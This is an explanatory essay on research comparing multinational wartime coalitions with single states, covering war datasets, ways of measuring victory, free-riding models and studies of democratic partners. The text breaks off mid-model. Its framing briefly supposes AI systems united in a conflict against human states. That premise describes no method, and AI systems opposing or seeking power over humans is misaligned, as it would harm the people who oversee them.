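# How Well Multinational Coalitions Fight Compared with Single States, and What This Suggests About Facing a United AI Opponent

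## What a wartime coalition is and how its success is counted

Political scientists define a wartime coalition as a group of states that coordinate their military activity against a common enemy during a war, with or without an earlier treaty. Examples include the great powers that combined against Napoleon, the Allies in both world wars, and the large group of states that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Partners bring troops, money and legitimacy, but they also bring their own aims, languages and generals, and they quarrel over command and over who bears the losses. Scholars try to measure how these benefits and drawbacks balance by comparing coalitions with states that fight alone. Most of their evidence comes from wars between states since 1816.

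The comparison also bears on a hypothetical conflict between human states and AI systems that pursue shared goals under one plan, without bargaining among themselves. Every opponent in the historical record was human, so any lesson for that conflict is an extrapolation.

### Four ways of being on the same side

An alliance, such as NATO, is a written agreement made before any war, in which states promise each other help, neutrality or consultation. Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, describes alliances as incomplete contracts, which the signatories may or may not honor in a crisis. Allies may fight the same war without fighting together. Germany and Japan were nominal allies in the Second World War, but Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, finds no integrated cooperation between them, and each often followed policies that harmed the other.

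A wartime coalition exists only where states coordinate. Morey sets the minimum at a joint military plan, so consultation alone does not qualify, but each government may keep its troops under its own officers. The Arab states that attacked Israel in 1948 meet this low standard because they had a common plan, although it fell apart before the fighting started.

War in parallel, in which several states fight the same enemy without a joint plan, falls below that bar. Catholic powers attacked the Roman Republic in 1849, but each wanted to be the one to recapture Rome and return it to the Pope, so they were closer to rivals than partners. Morey lists seven such cases, two of which (both Central American wars) are thinly documented.

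A battlefield coalition is smaller than a wartime coalition and consists of forces from two or more political communities, not necessarily states, that fight the same battle side by side. American special forces and the Northern Alliance, an Afghan armed movement, formed one in November 2001. Members of a wartime coalition may never form one if each holds its own stretch of front.

Wolford defines coalitions more broadly than Morey does, including states that jointly threaten war in a crisis, whether or not they end up fighting. A list of wars leaves out the success of a coalition so strong that its target gives in without a fight. This is one form of selection effect, a difference in results that comes from which states form coalitions, and when, rather than from the coalition itself.

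### How often states fight together

Wolford finds that 40% of interstate wars over the past two centuries were multilateral, meaning that at least one side had more than one state. Morey's earlier article, *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars* (2016), puts the share at about one-third of interstate conflicts and adds that most of these had a true coalition on at least one side. The figures may differ partly because of what counts as one war. In the 2018 paper, Morey splits the world wars by theater, because Germany fought alone on the Western Front in the First World War but beside Austria in the east. Each such split changes both the number of wars and the number of multilateral ones.

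The figure is lower for crises. Wolford finds a coalition on at least one side in about a quarter of international crises since the Second World War. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer's *Organizing for performance* (2020) counts at least one multinational coalition in 178 of 480 major land battles between 1900 and 2003, or 37%. Because every battle has two sides, coalitions could be as little as 19% of the sides.

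### The list of wars and the measure of strength

Nearly all of this research starts from the list of wars compiled by the Correlates of War Project (COW), which J. David Singer and Melvin Small founded and which set out to define war precisely enough to count it. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that an interstate war requires sustained combat between the armed forces of recognized states and at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, including deaths from wounds and from disease in the war zone. A state counts as a participant if it either commits 1,000 troops or loses 100 of them, so a government that sends a very small contingent can be recorded as a full participant.

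The current version of the COW list covers 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which also counts conflicts too small for the COW list, found eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946, according to Uppsala University's press release *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*. Statistics based on the COW list leave out these conflicts, which include the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel.

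Another limit is that COW researchers close one war and open another when the parties doing most of the fighting change. They record an interstate war against Iraq that lasted from March 19 to May 2, 2003, and ended in Iraq's defeat, and they classify the later fighting against the Iraqi resistance as a different type of war. The interstate data therefore include the six weeks in which the American-led coalition did well but not the years in which it struggled. The data on Afghanistan in 2001 follow the same pattern.

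The list also contains errors, or at least disputable judgments. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz rechecked it using COW's own rules and concluded that more than 30% of the 95 wars needed a correction to at least one key entry: whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it or who won. With so few wars, a few corrections can change a study's results.

Most studies measure strength with the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), called the capability score below. As the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, a state's score for a given year is the average of its shares of the world total in six quantities: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state with shares of 6%, 4%, 10%, 8%, 5% and 3% would score 0.06.

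A coalition's score is normally the sum of its members' scores. Morey concedes that summing assumes that every member contributes all its strength and that the forces combine perfectly, and calls both assumptions questionable. The sum is also not adjusted for distance. Spain could use only part of its military in its 1860s war off the Pacific coast of South America, but its score doesn't reflect this. The score also doesn't measure training, leadership or the quality of weapons.

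### What counts as winning

COW researchers follow the consensus of historians in deciding who won a war, rather than weighing gains against losses. They record every state on the winning side as a winner, whatever it contributed or suffered. Poland and Belgium are listed as victors in the Second World War, although Germany conquered both early on. Italy, which changed sides in 1943, has one record as a loser and another as a winner. The codebook, *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees, 2023), also has codes for compromises, stalemates and wars that turned into another type.

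Analysts then have to convert these codes into numbers, which Morey does in two ways. One gives a side 1 for a victory and 0 for anything else, so a draw counts the same as a defeat. The other gives 0 for a loss, 1 for a draw and 2 for a win. The recorded outcome also depends on how a war is divided. COW's founders coded the Korean War as a tie, but Morey splits it at the point where China intervened, and so records a victory for the American-led United Nations forces over North Korea and then a draw against North Korea and China together.

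Other researchers count battles instead. By 2022, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer's dataset, *Belligerents in Battle*, had grown to 984 sides in 492 battles from 62 wars (Military Strategy Magazine, 2022). Battles supply far more cases than wars do, and commanders have more control over them. But winning battles is only a means, and Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) note in *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* that a belligerent does not always need a military victory to succeed strategically.

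Governments care most about whether they got what they fought for, but this is the hardest outcome to code. In 1859 France fought alongside Piedmont, the kingdom leading the unification of Italy, but made peace before Piedmont had reached all its goals, because French leaders feared a strong Italy. Under COW's rule both states won. This is a serious gap for coalitions, since partners with different aims can share a victory and get very different results.

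### Counting states or counting sides

If three allies beat one state, counting by state gives three wins and one loss. Counting by warring side, which treats all the states on a side as one observation, gives one win and one loss. Both counts are arithmetically correct, but only the second matches what happened, which was one victory and one defeat.

Counting wins by state instead of by coalition distorts the results more as coalitions get larger. If a coalition of three wins one war and a coalition of two loses another, coalitions have won half their wars, but the count by state is three wins out of five. Because larger coalitions carry more weight in this count, it will overstate how often coalitions win if larger coalitions also win more often.

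A third method, common in international relations, breaks a war into pairs of enemies. Here the trouble lies less in the number of wins than in the measure of strength. Give the three allies capability scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and their enemy 0.04:

| Unit of analysis | Records | Results | Strength compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 3 wins, 1 loss | Each state's own score |
| Pair of enemies | 3 | 3 allied wins | Ally to enemy: 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 |
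| Warring side | 2 | 1 win, 1 loss | Allies to enemy: 1.5 |

When three states together defeat a state that is stronger than each of them but weaker than all three combined, data on pairs of states record three wins by a weaker state over a stronger one, although a stronger side beat a weaker one once. Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, argues that no statistical model can recover the truth about an event with many parties from data on pairs, and calls such data completely inappropriate for major wars. *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets* responds to this objection by repeating earlier studies of democracy and victory with records that keep all the parties to a war together, and several of the findings change.

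The raw COW file has one record per state, 337 in all according to the University of Lille's guide *Inter-State War Data (v. 4.0)*, so counting by side requires regrouping the records. Morey does this and gets 188 sides. The resulting sample is small, and the two sides of a war are not independent, since one side's win is usually the other's loss. Morey adjusts the margins of error for this dependence. Counting by side also leaves out what each member did, so the individual state is the right unit for some questions, such as why one government leaves a war while its partners fight on.

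### Three statistical tools

A regression estimates how much each measured feature of a side goes with a higher or lower chance of winning. Morey uses a logit regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score, *z*. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts *z* into a predicted probability between 0 and 1. Under Morey's published weights, a lone, undemocratic state whose enemy has the same capability score and starts the war has a *z* of −1.401, or about a 20% chance of victory. If the state starts the war itself, its score rises by 1.374 and its chance rises to about 49%. The two figures do not sum to 100%, partly because some wars end in draws and partly because the model estimates each side's chance separately.

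Predicted probabilities have margins of error, which are often wide in samples this small. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when no real difference existed.

Controlling for a variable means comparing cases that are alike in that variable. Coalitions tend to be stronger than single states, so the effect of strength may look like an effect of partnership in a plain comparison. Controlling for the capability score separates the two effects, but it cannot remove the influence of unmeasured factors. If states prefer to join wars that already look won, and no variable captures how the war looked at the time, coalitions will seem more effective than they are.

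Researchers study timing with the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next stretch of time, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 coalition members start their wars and five leave during the first year, the hazard that year is 5%. The wars of another 45 end by the close of the year, so only 50 members can still leave. If five of them leave in the second year, the hazard doubles to 10%, although the number of departures has not changed.

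### More likely to win than whom, given what strength?

Whether coalitions win more often depends on what they are compared with. In a comparison with the average single state, the strength a coalition's partners add counts in its favor. A government deciding whether to seek partners needs to compare the coalition's chances with its own chances alone. Comparing a coalition with a single state of the same total strength removes the benefit of added strength and leaves the effect of being many instead of one. This last comparison is the closest to the problem of facing a united opponent.

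Scholars have given three main answers to the question of how fighting as a coalition affects the odds of victory. The first is that coalitions win by pooling strength. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss argue in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) that partners add material capabilities and perhaps legitimacy and confidence, and Morey's 2016 article found that coalitions had better odds of victory than states outside one. The second is that coalitions waste strength because members hold back effort, pursue separate aims and decide slowly. The third, which Morey defends in a 2018 paper, is that coalitions do better the more control over their forces the members hand to a common commander.

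All three views are consistent with a much stronger coalition usually beating a weak state, but they imply different results when a coalition and a single state have equal total strength. If coalitions only pool strength, the two should have equal chances. If coalitions waste strength, the single state should win more often. If command decides the outcome, the coalition's chances should depend on who gives the orders.

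## The case that coalitions win by pooling strength

The first argument for fighting with partners is that each one adds soldiers and some money, weapons and industry. Partners also supply things that a capability score leaves out. The American army that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 could not have assembled in Saudi Arabia without Saudi ports and airfields. Partners on different borders can make the enemy divide its army. Morey argues that if the Arab states had kept to their 1948 war plan, attacks from several directions would have left Israel unable to reinforce every sector at once. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* also credits partners with bringing legitimacy and confidence, which help less directly. A government with many partners can more easily persuade its own public and neutral states that its cause is fair, and each new partner gives the others a reason to expect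 victory.

Partners also share the expense and casualties of a war. A state that bears half of each can usually keep fighting longer than one that bears all of both.

A government can also gain strength faster by finding partners than by building a bigger army, since recruiting and equipping troops takes years and partners already have them. A post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog describes coalitions as a way for states to gain extra military power. It says they have a "uniquely strong record" in interstate wars over the past two centuries, and that comparing only two rivals' strength can be misleading when either could find partners.

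### Attackers choose targets that will fight alone

Most wars never grow beyond the two states that began them. Gartner and Siverson (1996), in *War Expansion and War Outcome*, explain this by how attackers choose their targets. A government considering war has some idea of who would aid the other side, so it attacks only states that it believes it can beat and that nobody will help. If this is right, initiators should win most often in wars of one against one and least often when the target receives any help. Gartner and Siverson's probit regression on the outcomes of wars from 1816 to 1975 supported both predictions.

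When a third state did step in to defend the target, the attacker had probably misjudged the risk, and these were the wars that attackers lost most often. The targets were similar whether or not a third state stepped in, and were chosen partly for their weakness, so the partner is the most likely reason for the difference. The study also implies that war records understate the value of partners, because a state with dependable partners may never be attacked, and lists of wars leave out that success.

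Attackers choose their targets, which complicates any comparison between coalitions and single states. Lone attackers win often partly because they pick easy victims, and lone targets lose often for the same reason. A study that ignores who started each war mixes the two together. Attackers also win less often than they used to. Lindley and Schildkraut found that initiators won more than 70% of their wars before 1900 but only about a third since 1945, which suggests that governments have become worse at choosing wars they can win, or that such wars have become rarer.

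### How much partners add to the odds

Morey's 2016 article, *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars*, was the first general study of how well coalitions do in wars between states, covering 1816 to 2007. Morey accepts that coalitions have many drawbacks but concludes from their better odds of victory that the benefits outweigh them. In the later command study, Morey reports that coalitions win the majority of their wars. That is better than average, because a war has at most one winning side and the average side therefore wins no more than half the time.

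The 2016 article's finding held after corrections for selection effects and for endogeneity, the possibility that states join a side because it is already winning. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why states join wars, and scholars still dispute how much of the advantage comes from the partners.

The *Appendix* to Graham, Gartzke and Fariss's bar fight article is the fullest source on the size of the effect. It uses two samples from 1816 to 2000. One contains only wars and has about 340 records in the main tests of victory. The other adds lesser disputes in which a state at least made a show of force, and has more than 4,100 records. An ordered probit model predicts defeat, draw or victory, holding constant the state's own capability score, its opponents' combined score, how democratic it is, the quality of its troops and how prone the two states are to disputes with each other.

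One version of the model measures a side's size by the logarithm of its number of members, so that going from one member to two counts as much as going from four to eight. Its weight on this measure is 0.24 in wars and 0.35 in the wider sample. For a state with an even chance of winning alone, those weights imply the following chances of victory:

| Partners | Wars only | Wars and lesser disputes |
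|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 57% | 60% |
| Three | 63% | 69% |
| Seven | 69% | 77% |

These gains are useful but not overwhelming. In wars, the true effect of a first partner could be anywhere from zero to about 13 percentage points, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. When Graham and colleagues use a plain count of partners instead, the result for wars is significant at the 5% level. In that version, doubling a state's own capability score helps it about as much as adding two and a half partners.

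The wars-only result weakens again when Graham and colleagues control for who started the war. The weight on each partner falls from about 0.04 to between 0.031 and 0.036, and it is not statistically significant at the 5% level in any of the four versions. The effect barely changes in the wider sample. Initiators are less likely to win in the same models, whereas starting a war helps according to Morey's weights for whole sides. The method of counting may explain part of this disagreement. Graham and colleagues record each state separately, and the states under attack in the world wars belonged to large coalitions that won, so each of those wars adds many winning targets to the data.

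Graham and colleagues calculate their margins of error to allow for allies sharing one outcome, but counting by state still gives large coalitions extra weight. Their data list 32 members for the 1991 coalition, so a single lopsided war can count many times.

They conclude that the effect of coalition size on victory varies little from one period to another, and this is true in the wider sample. In wars, however, the weight per partner falls from 0.071 before 1946 to 0.011 in the Cold War decades. That drop is not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but the data include too few wars since 1945 to show that partners still help as much as they used to.

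### Why democracies have more partners

Graham, Gartzke and Fariss counted partners to explain why democracies win so many wars. According to their summary in Good Authority, *Hey China, this is why democracies beat autocracies in a fight*, democracies win almost all the wars they start and about two-thirds of those in which they are the target. The three researchers think democracies win mostly because they bring more partners, while other scholars credit better soldiers or fuller mobilization.

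Their explanation depends on what each side is fighting for. Some aims, such as territory and oil, lose value when partners share them. Others, such as open sea lanes or respect for existing borders, are worth about as much to each country however many others benefit. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of winning alone and a 70% chance with one partner. If the prize is territory that the two would split equally, the state can expect 40% of the territory's value by fighting alone but only 35% with the partner, so it would do better alone, leaving aside the lives and money lost in the war. If the prize is open sea lanes, the partner raises the expected value from 40% to 70% of the total, and a second partner could only raise it further.

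Democratic leaders depend on large numbers of voters, whom they can satisfy most efficiently with benefits that everyone enjoys, such as stability or trade. Autocrats depend on a small circle of supporters, whom they can reward with cash or control over valuable assets. Autocracies are therefore more likely to go to war for spoils that they would have to share with partners, and they keep their coalitions small even when this makes defeat more likely.

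Graham and colleagues use the Korean War as one of two cases to illustrate the idea. They count 22 members in the US-led coalition, including 16 democracies, most of which were far from Korea and had no claim to its territory. Late in the war, South Korea wanted to fight on for more land, but none of its partners would support it. Most members sent few troops, but Graham and colleagues argue that if joining required so little, autocracies could easily have joined too, and very few did.

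Of the 31 Gulf War coalition members with data, nine were Arab states that scored zero out of 10 on the measure of democracy, and the other 22 averaged about 9. The distant democracies worked with the regional autocracies without major trouble. Graham and colleagues attribute this to compatible aims, since all the members wanted to restore the old border. This suggests that shared aims hold a coalition together even when its members have very different governments.

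Graham and colleagues consistently find that democracies have more partners than autocracies. Using a yes-or-no measure of democracy and controlling for the strength of both sides, they estimate that democracies had about 2.2 times as many partners in wars and 2.8 times as many in the wider sample. They then jointly estimate one equation for whether a state has partners and another for whether it wins. In this model, a state's score on a scale of democracy has practically no effect on victory in wars once the number of partners is included. Some simpler models give different results. In one, being a democracy raises an even chance of victory in war to about 69%, even with the number of partners held constant. Their claim that coalition size accounts for most of the democratic advantage, and in some versions all of it, therefore depends on the choice of model.

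The evidence for the two halves of the explanation is also strongest in different periods. The link between democracy and larger coalitions is strongest in recent decades, and in wars before 1946 it almost disappears on one of the two measures of democracy. But the link between partners and victory in wars looks strongest before 1946. This is much less of a problem in the wider sample, where partners help about equally before and after 1945.

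These models all use regime type as a proxy for what states were fighting for, and other research gives reasons to doubt that the proxy is reliable. In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam find that democracies will start wars of empire when their publics consent, which does not fit a theory that democracies fight mainly for benefits everyone can share.

*What Makes a World War?* (Ruggiero 2023) uses a model of states' decisions to attack or join, fitted to 2,436 disputes between 1816 and 2014, to estimate who gained from victory. In the nineteenth century, the benefits typically went to every country on the winning side, including those that had not fought. After the Cold War, they went almost entirely to the countries that fought. This could still fit with the finding that modern democracies gather partners around shared aims, because a benefit that goes only to those who fight, such as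 the goodwill of a powerful ally, need not shrink when more of them share it. Neither study tests whether modern coalitions form around benefits of this kind.

### More partners or better partners

Ajin Choi, a political scientist at Yonsei University, offers a rival explanation in which the quality of partners matters more than their number. Michael Desch had claimed in 2002 that regime type hardly affects who wins wars and that democratic allies are no more likely to win than others. In *The Power of Democratic Cooperation* (2003), Choi presented evidence against the claim about allies and attributed the advantage of democratic partners to two features of their politics.

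Veto players are people or institutions, such as a legislature, whose consent a government needs before it can change policy. They make it harder for a leader to abandon a partner on a whim. Transparency also helps, because open debate lets partners see what a democracy intends and whether its commitment is weakening, so they can plan around it with less fear of a surprise.

Choi might advise a government looking for help to choose a democratic partner over an equally strong autocratic one, whereas Graham's group would advise it to find more partners. The two positions partly overlap, since Choi's 2004 follow-up study found that autocratic partners also improve a state's chances of winning, though by less.

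Graham and colleagues tested whether the quality of democracies' partners, rather than the number, could explain why democracies win so often. If democracies were such reliable partners that a few were enough, democracies that fight alongside one another should need smaller coalitions, but their coalitions are larger. Graham and colleagues also note that in Choi's own 2004 study, democratic partners did not help democracies significantly more than they helped other states, so a preference for partnering with one another cannot explain why democracies in particular win so often.

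But democracies may end up in large coalitions because all states want democratic partners and so make them more offers. Graham and colleagues checked this using formal alliances, which exist in peacetime as well as in war. If states generally preferred democratic allies, pairs of autocracies should be the least likely to have an alliance. Instead, states were more likely to ally with governments like their own. In any given year, the probability of an alliance was 9.4% for two democracies, 7.7% for two autocracies and 3.0% for a mixed pair.

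This is good evidence that the popularity of democracies does not explain the size of their coalitions, but it is weaker evidence against Choi. Alliances differ from wartime coalitions, and the Cold War blocs would produce much the same pattern, since they divided countries by regime regardless of how reliable each thought the others were. The test also leaves out Choi's central claim that a democratic partner contributes more once fighting starts. Graham and colleagues accept that democracies may be better partners. Both explanations could be right, since democracies could have more partners and each democratic partner could add somewhat more.

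Reiter and Stam find that neither economic power nor democracies banding together explains why democracies win. In their account, elected leaders fear the political cost of defeat and so start only wars they are likely to win, and democratic soldiers fight with more initiative and under better leaders. Graham and colleagues found some support for the point about leaders, because any advantage democracies have beyond what their partners provide is larger in the conflicts they start. They regard Reiter and Stam's account as compatible with their own.

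### What a partner's strength is worth

All the estimates from Graham's group compare a state that has partners with a similar state that has none. They control for the state's own strength and its enemies' strength, but not for the total strength of its side, so they cannot show whether a coalition fights as well as a single state of equal total strength.

If coalitions win by pooling strength, the combined capability of a state's partners should predict victory at least as well as the number of partners, which gives Luxembourg the same weight as Britain. In their wider sample, both measures predict victory. For wars, the models that estimate partners and victory together show a significant effect for the number of partners in some versions, but none for their combined strength. The number of partners may reflect something other than material power, perhaps legitimacy or the tendency of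 small states to join a side that already looks like winning.

The same models can be used to compare a partner's strength with a state's own. Suppose a state has an even chance of victory, and its side's capability score then rises by 0.05, which is 5% of the world total. In a war, its chance of victory rises to about 60% if the added strength is its own, but only to about 52% if it belongs to partners. In the wider sample the effects are nearly equal, with about 54% for the state's own strength and 55% for its partners'. These estimates are rough, and the one for partners in wars is too uncertain to rule out a much larger effect, or none. A plausible reason for the contrast is that a partner may only need to show up in a dispute that stops short of war, whereas in a war its army has to fight effectively alongside someone else's.

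## The case that a coalition is weaker than the sum of its members

A partner's army may add less to a state's strength than the state's own troops would, because another government decides how hard it fights. Victory usually benefits every member of a coalition, including those that did little to win it, so each has a reason to leave the worst of the fighting to the others. Economists call this free riding.

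A coalition can be weaker than the sum of its members even if none of them is lazy or dishonest. A government planning an offensive counts all of its own casualties but has little reason to count the benefit to its partners. If every member does this, all of them hold back, and the coalition fights less hard than they would all prefer. Partners may also want different things from the war, and each has to think about where its army will be when the fighting stops.

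### What two allies lose by deciding separately

A small model shows how much free riding can cost. Two equal allies face one state that is as strong as each of them. All three choose an effort, a single number that stands for the troops, money and risk they commit. If the allies' efforts are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the enemy's is *f*, the allies' chance of winning is their share of the total:

*p* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *f*)

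Each state values victory at 1, and an effort of *e* costs it *e*²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Bloch (2010) surveys the many models of alliances that treat war as this kind of contest.

Each state raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Under this cost rule, extra effort costs a state *e* per unit when its effort is *e*. The gain depends on how much the extra effort shifts the odds. If *T* is the total effort of all three states, an ally's extra effort raises *p* at the rate *f*/*T*², and the enemy's lowers it at the rate 2*e*/*T*², because the two allies each contribute *e*.

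If the allies choose separately, each sets *e* = *f*/*T*², and the enemy sets *f* = 2*e*/*T*². Dividing the second equation by the first gives *f*/*e* = 2*e*/*f*, so *f*² = 2*e*² and *f* is about 1.41*e*. The allies' chance of winning is 2*e*/(2*e* + 1.41*e*), or about 59%.

Now suppose the allies choose their efforts for their joint benefit. Each ally counts its partner's gain as well as its own, so victory is worth 2 and its condition becomes *e* = 2*f*/*T*², while the enemy's condition stays the same. Dividing one condition by the other gives *f*/*e* = *e*/*f*, so all three efforts are equal and the allies win about 67% of the time.

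A state facing the same enemy alone would choose an effort of 0.5 and have a 50% chance of winning. When it gains a partner, it cuts its effort to about 0.35. It still benefits from the partner, but because of free riding the allies get only about half of the improvement they could have had. If they could bind themselves to the joint plan, each one's expected gain, net of effort, would rise from 0.53 to 0.56. But if one ally keeps to that plan, the other does better by doing a little less.

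Larger coalitions lose more. The same steps give these chances against a single enemy equal to each member:

| Equal allies | Each chooses separately | All choose for their joint benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 9 | 75% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, four allies who decide separately do only as well as two who decide together, and nine do only as well as three. Each new member still raises the odds of winning, so the argument is consistent with the finding that coalitions win more often than single states.

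The size of the loss depends on how steeply costs rise with effort. If every unit of effort cost the same, two allies choosing separately would win only 50% of the time, and the second ally would add nothing to the odds. If costs rose more steeply than in the example, the gap between separate and joint decisions would shrink. Governments at war probably move along this range as they commit more forces, because sending the first division abroad requires little sacrifice, while sending the last one leaves the country undefended.

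Allies rarely have equal stakes either. If one ally in the example values victory at 2 and the other still values it at 1, the first puts in twice as much effort as the second. The second cuts its effort from 0.35 to 0.28, although the coalition's chance of winning rises from 59% to 63%. Wolford and a co-author (2026) find a similar pattern in a model of coalitions led by a great power. The more the great power stands to gain from a war, the better the coalition deters its enemy and the more the partners free ride.

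### Partners who want different things

The example so far assumes a prize that both allies can enjoy in full, such as a restored border. But allies who win territory have to divide it. If the two allies split a prize worth 1 equally, each fights for only half of it and sets *e* = *f*/(2*T*²). The enemy then puts in twice the effort of either ally, and the allies' chance of winning falls to 50%, the same as for one state fighting alone for the whole prize.

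One remedy is to give each ally a share of the prize in proportion to its contribution. Boudreau and Sanders study such agreements in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, and say a fixed division of the prize is one of the things that hinder joint effort. In the example, a proportional rule brings the chance of victory back up to 67%, because each ally now fights partly to beat the enemy and partly to earn more of the prize than its partner. Governments would struggle to write such a contract before a war, since they cannot easily measure each other's effort and no court would enforce the terms.

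Coalition partners sometimes have different aims. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States both wanted to defeat Germany but disagreed about the Mediterranean. Winston Churchill pressed for operations in the Aegean in 1943 and later for an advance from Italy through Slovenia toward Vienna, which might have brought Western troops into central Europe before the Soviet army. American commanders saw these plans as distractions from the invasion of France and suspected that they served Britain's postwar interests. When British troops occupied several Greek islands in autumn 1943, the Americans would not divert significant forces to hold them, and Germany captured the islands. The next summer, the Americans insisted on moving divisions out of Italy to land in southern France, over Churchill's objections.

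A sharper conflict of interest led France to make an early peace in 1859. After France and Piedmont beat Austria at Magenta and Solferino, Napoleon III met the Austrian emperor at Villafranca and agreed to terms that gave Piedmont Lombardy but let Austria keep Venetia. Piedmont's prime minister, Cavour, resigned in protest.

This is a different problem from free riding. In the two-ally example, both allies would gain if each could hold the other to a higher effort. France held back in 1859 because more effort would have produced a stronger Italy than it wanted, and no scheme for sharing the burden would have changed that.

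### The costs of working together

Coalitions also lose strength even when their members agree on the goal and try hard. The political scientist Patricia Weitsman argues this at length in *With a Little Help from Our Friends*. She describes an incident near Basra in March 2003, when two American pilots mistook a British patrol for the enemy. The vehicles carried bright orange identification panels, and the British soldiers tried to call the pilots off by radio, but the Americans were on a different frequency. The attack killed one soldier. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed nine British soldiers, as many as the enemy did.

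Armies that fight alone also fire on their own troops by mistake. Nearly a quarter of American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War came from friendly fire, mostly from other Americans. Partners add to the danger because they use different equipment and procedures and keep secrets from one another. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, the United States withheld information about missions that used its most advanced weapons, so American aircraft sometimes appeared on allied radar without warning. Weitsman also argues that the alliance's slow decisions by committee made that campaign less effective.

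Partners can also be expensive. The United States paid about $240 million toward equipment, meals, transport and medical supplies for Poland's first deployment to Iraq, and in fiscal year 2005 it paid the Czech Republic about $43,000 per soldier. It also offered other governments aid, loan guarantees and access to weapons in return for their support. A state that spends money on partners has less left for its own forces, and a sum of capability scores does not account for this.

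Weitsman goes further and argues that partners made an American victory in Iraq less likely. The evidence for this is thinner. The United States supplied about 95% of the troops in Iraq at the time of the essay, so the partners' military contribution could hardly have decided the result. Weitsman argues that partners did harm mainly through the effect on morale and public opinion when they left. Partners also do not always cost the leading state money. In the 1991 Gulf War, other governments gave the United States an estimated $54 billion toward projected war costs of $61 billion. Weitsman credits that coalition's success to the diplomacy that built it.

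### Estimating a coalition's effective power

These mechanisms are plausible, but examples cannot show how much they matter on average. In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay built some of them into a statistical model of two centuries of disputes. They treat a coalition's power as depending on its members' effort as well as their raw capabilities. Because partners free ride and compete with one another, that power is not the sum of what each member could achieve alone.

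The model gives each state a force multiplier, the fighting power it gets from one unit of effort. A state's effective power is its multiplier times the effort it chooses, and a coalition's is the sum of its members' effective power. Each side's chance of victory is its share of the two sides' combined power. Suppose one ally has a multiplier of 2 and an effort of 0.3, and another has a multiplier of 1 and an effort of 0.1. Their power is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which gives them a 54% chance of winning against an enemy with a power of 0.6. If the second ally had matched the first's effort, the same raw capabilities would have given them a power of 0.9 and a 60% chance.

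The model also covers the crisis before a war, in which the two sides bargain over a settlement. Governments in the model anticipate how a war would go, so their strength affects the bargaining even if no war follows. A leader who threatens war and then backs down may lose political support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost, and that risk affects how credible the threat is. Including crises also makes it possible to count successes won without war, which lists of wars leave out.

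Nobody has recorded how much effort each state made in each dispute, so Kenkel and Ramsay infer it using a method called structural estimation. They write down the choices each government faces, assume that each does the best it can given what the others do, and search for the multipliers and audience costs that make the recorded disputes most likely. The method can answer questions that an ordinary regression cannot, but its answers depend on the assumed behavior. Free riding follows from the assumption that governments choose effort in their own interest, rather than being a finding from the data. The data are used to estimate how much power each kind of state gets from its effort.

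*A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2016), an early version presented as slides, used 2,295 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001, with 5,451 participants. If every dispute had set one state against another, there would have been 4,590 participants. The other 861 were additional partners, so at most 38% of the disputes can have involved more than one state on a side. The model's estimates of states' strength therefore come mostly from disputes in which no state had a partner.

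The published article reports that demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness, and that regime type and geopolitical considerations matter less. This fits poorly with the theory that democracies win because their soldiers fight better, though democracies could still gain from having more partners. In the 2016 version, Kenkel and Ramsay found that economic and political characteristics had no discernible effect on states' ability and willingness to fight. That version's model gave each side a single payoff, with all its members' costs subtracted, while free riding is central to the published model. The later result replaces the earlier one, but the change suggests that the estimates are sensitive to how the model is set up.

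Once the multipliers are known, the model can simulate a dispute with different participants. Kenkel and Ramsay use it to test the claim that the United States could have changed the course of both world wars by joining sooner, even if its allies had responded by free riding. In the simulation, every government chooses its effort again after the Americans join, whereas a simple sum of capabilities would add American strength and leave British and French effort unchanged. The two-ally example shows how the claim could hold, since the odds still improved even though the first ally cut its effort by almost a third when it gained a partner.

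A simulation like this may overstate what the United States could have done at short notice, because population and economic output measure what a country could eventually bring to a war. The American army was small in 1914, and the United States took about a year after declaring war in April 1917 to put a large force into battle in France.

### Rivals as harder-working allies

In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (2019), Niou and Zeigler dispute part of this argument, claiming that distrust between allies can make a coalition stronger because a government that fears its partner will not let its own defenses run down. Many coalitions bring together states that distrust each other. Russia and the Ottoman Empire, for example, had fought at least ten wars when they became allies in 1833.

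In their model, three states divide their resources between production and fighting, and a side's chance of winning is again its share of all fighting effort. The winners take whatever the loser did not spend on fighting, and allies divide it in proportion to what each put in. Niou and Zeigler then add *v*, the probability that the two allies fall out and fight each other as well as the enemy. If the enemy holds a share *w* of all resources, let *K* = *w* + *v*(1 − *w*). The allies then spend (1 + *K*)²/9 on fighting and the enemy spends (1 + *K*)(2 − *K*)/9, so the chance that the enemy loses simplifies to (1 + *K*)/3. For three equal states, the formulas give:

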